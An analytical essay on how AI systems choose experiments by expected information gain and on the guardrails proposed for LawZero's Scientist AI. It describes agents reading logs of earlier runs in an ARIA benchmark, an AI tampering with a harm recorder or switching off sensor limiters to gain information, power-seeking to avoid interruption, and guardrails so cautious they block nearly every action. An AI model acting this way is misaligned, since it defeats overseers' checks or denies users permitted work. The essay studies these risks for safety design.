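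A short list of candidates can moderate even a maximising rule. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026), a language model proposes a finite number of experiments and the learner picks the one with the highest EIG. If the proposals were a random selection from the 100 candidates above, a list of five would contain an extreme experiment 42% of the time and a list of twenty 90% of the time. More computation would therefore make the choices more extreme. (Real proposals are not random, and a language model may favour the experiments that people usually run.)

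### When theories disagree about harm

In the 2025 proposal, the same system also serves as a guardrail. It estimates the probability that an action violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule, and blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold. Bengio and colleagues mention a stricter option, raising a warning if harm is plausible under any reasonable interpretation.

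The choice between an average and a veto matters even more when the uncertainty is about how the world works. Disagreement among theories raises an experiment's EIG, and disagreement about whether the experiment is dangerous also raises the uncertainty about harm. Suppose theory A has 95% of the posterior probability and theory B has 5%, and consider two experiments.

| | Disputed experiment | Undisputed experiment |
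|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm under theory A | 0% | 2.5% |
| Chance of harm under theory B | 50% | 2.5% |
| Average chance of harm | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Highest chance under either theory | 50% | 2.5% |
| Information from seeing whether harm occurs | 0.12 bit | 0 |

Both experiments pass a 5% limit on the average risk. The generator then ranks the disputed one higher, because only its result can distinguish the theories. The limit therefore keeps the risk per experiment below 5% but still lets the learner seek out experiments whose risk its theories disagree about. Rejecting any experiment that even one plausible theory rates as too risky blocks the disputed experiment and allows the other.

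The veto also leaves unresolved the uncertainty about theory B that led to it. Each harmless run of the disputed experiment would halve the odds of theory B, so six would reduce its probability from 5% to below 0.1%. But if B is true, the chance that all six runs would be harmless is less than 2%.

A different experiment may settle the question safely. If a small sample has a 90% chance of warming slightly under theory B and a 10% chance under theory A, two small samples that stay cool would reduce B's probability to 0.06%. A veto that ignores theories below 0.1% would then permit the large experiment. This gradual approach, also used in safe active learning on engines, depends on the dangerous theory predicting some harmless early sign.

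Many informative experiments involve no such conflict. If two theories disagree only about the colour of a precipitate, a test can provide up to 1 bit of information, and there is no reason for either guardrail to block it. The conflict is likely to be worst at extreme inputs, where theories that fit the same data tend to disagree about many things at once, including what will break.

### What a cautious guardrail can guarantee

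Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, worked out when a veto gives a guarantee against harm. Suppose one of several theories is right, but we don't know which. A vote among them can go wrong if the right theory is in the minority, whereas the most pessimistic theory's estimate of harm can never be lower than the right theory's. The difficulty is deciding which theories are plausible enough to include.

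One of their results covers independent observations from a fixed source. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the chance of harm it predicts, then uses the prediction of the theory with the highest product as the bound. After enough data, the true chance of harm is never above this bound. The proof does not specify how much data is enough, and before that point the bound can fall when a theory predicts more harm. In the disputed experiment, theory B has the higher product (0.025) and the bound is 50%. If theory A predicted a 3% chance of harm instead of none, its product would be 0.0285 and the bound would drop to 3%. A guardrail with a 5% limit would then allow the experiment, even though it had become more dangerous. A 5% limit on the average prediction, weighted by posterior probability, would block it because that average would rise to 5.35%.

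Experiments chosen in the light of earlier results are not independent observations, so a Scientist AI would need their other result, which has no such requirement. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability. A theory stays on the committee if it holds at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If

α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory),

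then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true theory is on the committee at every step, and the highest chance of harm predicted by any member is a valid bound.

With two theories that start out equally likely and δ = 5%, α must be below 2.5%, so theory B can still block an experiment with a posterior probability of 5%. With 1,024 equally likely theories, α must be below about 0.005%, so a theory with a posterior probability of one in twenty thousand can block an experiment. The guarantee therefore makes a system more cautious as it considers more theories. It also requires that one of the theories is exactly right. If none is, no theory's estimate is guaranteed to be high enough.

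Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails in a simulated game with ten actions and 1,024 theories about which features of an action bring reward. The agent favours actions with high expected reward, but a reward above a certain level causes an explosion that ends the episode. Each episode lasts up to 25 actions, and the researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each setting.

- With α close to zero, the committee guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died and earned little.
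- With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent died often. It usually underestimated the harm of the most dangerous actions.
- With middling values, it performed much like a limit on the average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse.

A strict enough limit on the average prevented all deaths. A limit of 10% per action did not, as expected, since taking 25 actions with a 10% risk each gives a 93% chance of dying. In these tests, the cautious rule had no clear advantage over the simpler one except where it blocked nearly everything. The agent sought reward rather than information, so the game does not test a guardrail against a generator that favours disputed experiments.

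Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as their first open problem. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict that harmless actions will cause harm. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe actions. The drawback for new experiments is that the mentor would have to run them first.

### Tampering with the sources of information

Bengio and colleagues also warned in 2025 that an AI that designs experiments might tamper with the sources of its information gain. Adding random noise to an instrument would not raise the expected information gain, but the AI could raise it by switching off a limiter that keeps a sensor within its safe range or by getting into other people's records.

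Something like the last case has happened on a small scale. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes how the agency placed Albert, a system built on language models, in virtual worlds to discover their unfamiliar laws by experiment. In early runs, some agents instead tried to read the logs of previous attempts when these were visible. ARIA points out that this is not irrational, since old logs are useful evidence, but it spoiled the comparison between runs. Its staff then isolated the runs from one another.

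The 2025 proposal would exclude such hacking from the scope of an experiment and treat the AI's own computations as outside the hypothetical world in which it evaluates experiments. Altering the AI's code would then not raise an experiment's calculated value. People would still have to define what counts as hacking when it involves instruments and records, because reading old logs, for example, ruins a benchmark but is good practice in an ordinary laboratory.

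Bengio and colleagues considered a harder case in their 2024 paper, involving the device that records harm. Suppose one theory predicts that the data will show harm whenever harm occurs, and a rival predicts that they will show it only when the recorder registers it. While the recorder works, both theories make the same predictions, so no ordinary experiment can separate them. Their predictions differ only if harm occurs while the recorder is off. If both theories are equally likely, an experiment that creates this situation has an EIG of 1 bit, while ordinary experiments have an EIG of zero on this question. A learner that chose experiments by information gain about these two theories would therefore choose to tamper with the recorder. A veto can stop this if α is small enough to keep both theories on the committee and the first theory counts tampering as harm.

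### The 2026 revision

By 2026 the plan had changed. Bengio and colleagues are building the system at an organisation called LawZero. *The Scientist AI*, by LawZero researchers Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, acknowledges that illuminating experiments can be harmful and states that the system will not perform any. The system also does not seek to understand more than it can deduce from past data. If theories A and B fit all past observations equally well, it averages over them instead of looking for an experiment to decide between them. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* likewise describes the central component, the Predictor, as "not really a scientist" but more like a network of theories that people can question.

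*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules for training the Predictor, which learns to match the Bayesian posterior for a fixed dataset. Developers may record what happens after deployment, but they may add these observations only to a larger dataset for a later training run. They may not choose between versions of the Predictor based on how well those versions performed after deployment.

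These rules remove the Predictor's incentive to influence which data people collect. Its training loss depends on a dataset that already exists, so it cannot lower the loss by getting people to run an informative experiment or by tampering with an instrument.

They leave the choice of experiments to people or to the scaffolding, the ordinary program code that sends questions to the Predictor and decides what to do with the answers. Training, asking, choosing, experimenting and training again is still active learning, with longer gaps between rounds. Fornasiere and colleagues say that users have no way to give the system a drive to resolve uncertainty. But a user who asks how probable a result is under theory A and under theory B can work out the EIG by hand. Anyone who does this for many experiments and picks the one with the highest EIG has rebuilt the maximising learner, including its preference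 for the heaviest load.

Bengio and colleagues require every selection step in the scaffolding to follow explicit, audited criteria. This makes the selection rule easier to see and change, for instance by adding a penalty for stronger interventions, scoring by EPIG for stated targets, or using a design that allows for a wrong model. But an auditor could also approve the rule "choose the experiment with the highest expected information gain" without objection. The paper leaves the safety of scaffolding that acts as an agent to future work.

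The 2026 guardrail checks answers before the scaffolding releases them. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, and the guardrail estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number will lead to harm, so the system withholds the prediction. If the designers list laboratory accidents among the harms, the same check also covers answers that would lead someone to run a dangerous experiment.

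In the formal version, the guardrail compares the log-odds of harm with and without the answer. A rise from 0.1% to 2.5% increases the log-odds by 3.2, and a rise from 1% to 2.5% increases them by 0.9, so a threshold of 2 would block only the first. Because the guardrail uses a single probability averaged over theories, it would use 2.5% in the disputed experiment rather than theory B's 50%. Any extra caution would have to come from lowering the threshold.

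Small increases can also accumulate. If each of ten answers raises the log-odds of harm by 0.5 and the increases add up, the chance goes from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.5%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that individually acceptable releases could combine in this way, and that designers must check or assume that the total stays within bounds.

Giving up experiments also has a downside for safety. Bengio and colleagues state that their theorems do not settle whether the dataset contains enough information to recognise the relevant hazards. They also compare the Predictor's possible overconfidence to overconfidence in established scientific theories that failed when experiments reached untested conditions. The guardrail's estimates will therefore tend to be least reliable for extreme experiments, and improving those estimates requires someone to collect data nearer to the extremes.

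### Whether choosing informative experiments is goal-directed

LawZero considers a system agentic to the extent that it combines intelligence, a wide range of possible actions, and goal-directedness. Fornasiere and colleagues define goal-directedness as "preferring one environmental outcome to another, all else being equal". A chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. An ordinary classifier has no such preference, but one that artificially gives double weight to one class does.

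There is a good argument that choosing experiments by EIG is not goal-directed in this sense, because the score does not depend on which theory turns out to be right. If we swap the labels "yes" and "no", or theory A and theory B, every experiment keeps its score. The rule therefore doesn't favor any outcome, unlike a drug company that hopes for a positive result.

The opposing argument is that a selected experiment changes the world. Putting the heaviest load on the spring produces a revealing measurement, while leaving it unloaded does not, so a rule that picks the heaviest load favours one environmental outcome over another, whatever the measurement turns out to be. If the system plans many experiments ahead, the same preference gives it reasons to acquire more instruments and avoid interruptions. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues raised a similar concern about an AI that maximises the long-term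 accuracy of its predictions, since it could succeed by making the world more predictable. They also warned that sampling high-probability plans might mimic reward maximisation.

The second argument seems stronger, at least for the component that selects the experiments. The network that estimates the EIG only answers queries, much as the Predictor does. LawZero treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree, and a rule that ranks a short list once for a person has very little of it. Fornasiere and colleagues appear to agree, since they describe their system as disinterested partly because it has no drive to resolve uncertainty.

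LawZero's formal test, called consequence-invariance, might not detect a preference for informative results. The test swaps future outcomes that the prior treats alike and requires the predictions to change to match. Bengio and colleagues illustrate it with a point that moves left or right along a line, partly in response to published predictions. A Predictor that passes the test cannot steer the point from both sides towards a target such as +5, because the mirror image of that behaviour would aim at −5. It could still steer the point towards zero, which is its own mirror image. A preference for informative results has a similar symmetry, because swapping "yes" and "no" leaves the information gain unchanged. Bengio and colleagues also apply the requirement to training and not to the scaffolding, so it would not cover a rule for choosing experiments.

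None of this affects the physical risk. A list of the 100 experiments in random order has no goals, but a laboratory that worked through it would still run all ten extreme ones. A fuel line bursts at the same pressure however the setting was chosen. The robot scientist, by contrast, deliberately pursued information but had only harmless experiments to choose from. Removing goals protects against a system that schemes to get more data, but preventing harmful experiments requires limits on the experiments themselves.

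### What automated laboratories and language models choose

AI systems already choose experiments, though no Scientist AI does. None of the 2026 accounts described here measures whether their choices lean towards extremes.

Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots make and test materials overnight and an AI agent proposes the next round. The lab works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, and people set the direction of its research. In another project, an OpenAI agent connected to Ginkgo Bioworks' robots ran more than 36,000 different reactions and cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. The article does not report how the chosen temperatures, doses or concentrations compared with the permitted ranges.

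The speed does bear on the 2025 proposal, in which people carry out the experiments and could object to a dangerous one. A person who spent one minute checking each of 36,000 reactions would need 600 hours. If each experiment carried a risk of 1 in 10,000, that many would lead to 3.6 accidents on average. (Making proteins without living cells is far safer than that.)

Some language models explore too little, the opposite error from a learner that always seeks the unknown. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models a fixed budget of noisy measurements to find the best of many candidates. Three models spent most of the budget re-testing candidates they had already measured. Giving them a list of untried candidates reduced the re-testing. On an artificial set of candidates, another model trusted single readings too much, and all five made worse final choices than a simple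 scripted strategy. The models' goal was to find a good candidate, so the result does not show what they would do if asked to reduce uncertainty.

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of experiments chosen by language models. In each of 22 simulated worlds with unusual laws of motion, a model places test particles, decides when to measure them, and then submits a law and an explanation. In a comparison version, the starting positions were random. The two strongest of the eleven models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, did better with their own experiments than with random ones, but choosing the experiments made little difference for the open-source models.

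Wiemann and colleagues also classified the failures of these two models on 11 of the worlds. In 8 of Claude's 30 failed runs and 1 of GPT-5.5's 20, the main problem was that the model measured only what its favourite hypothesis predicted and did not design experiments to separate competing hypotheses. A learner that maximised EIG over several theories would avoid this mistake as long as the right theory was among them.

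Two of Claude's published runs moved towards extremes, in opposite directions. In a world where the force regularly reverses, Claude decided early that the force was constant, then measured at shorter and shorter times, where the reversal is undetectable. This resembles the learner that keeps measuring where its wrong model already fits. In a world with heavy measurement noise, Claude calculated that the effect would be invisible over short times, so it planned very long experiments with many repeats, which resembles choosing high-leverage points. Two runs are too few to show which tendency is more common.

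A short instruction can also hide how extreme an experiment is. *Designing Informative Actions* (2026) points out that such an instruction leaves many choices to whoever carries it out, and that these choices determine how much the experiment reveals. "Heat the sample", for example, does not specify a temperature. In 30 artificial situations, asking language models for a complete design rather than just an action's name increased the efficiency of the affordable experiments by 466% for one family of models and 328% for another. A guardrail also needs the complete design, because it cannot estimate the risk of heating a sample without knowing the temperature.

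Measuring a model's tendency to choose extreme inputs would not be difficult. Wiemann and colleagues' simulator records every starting position and measurement time, and its random version provides a baseline. Researchers could check how often a model chooses values in the outer tenth of the permitted range, then widen the range and see whether the choices move outwards with it.
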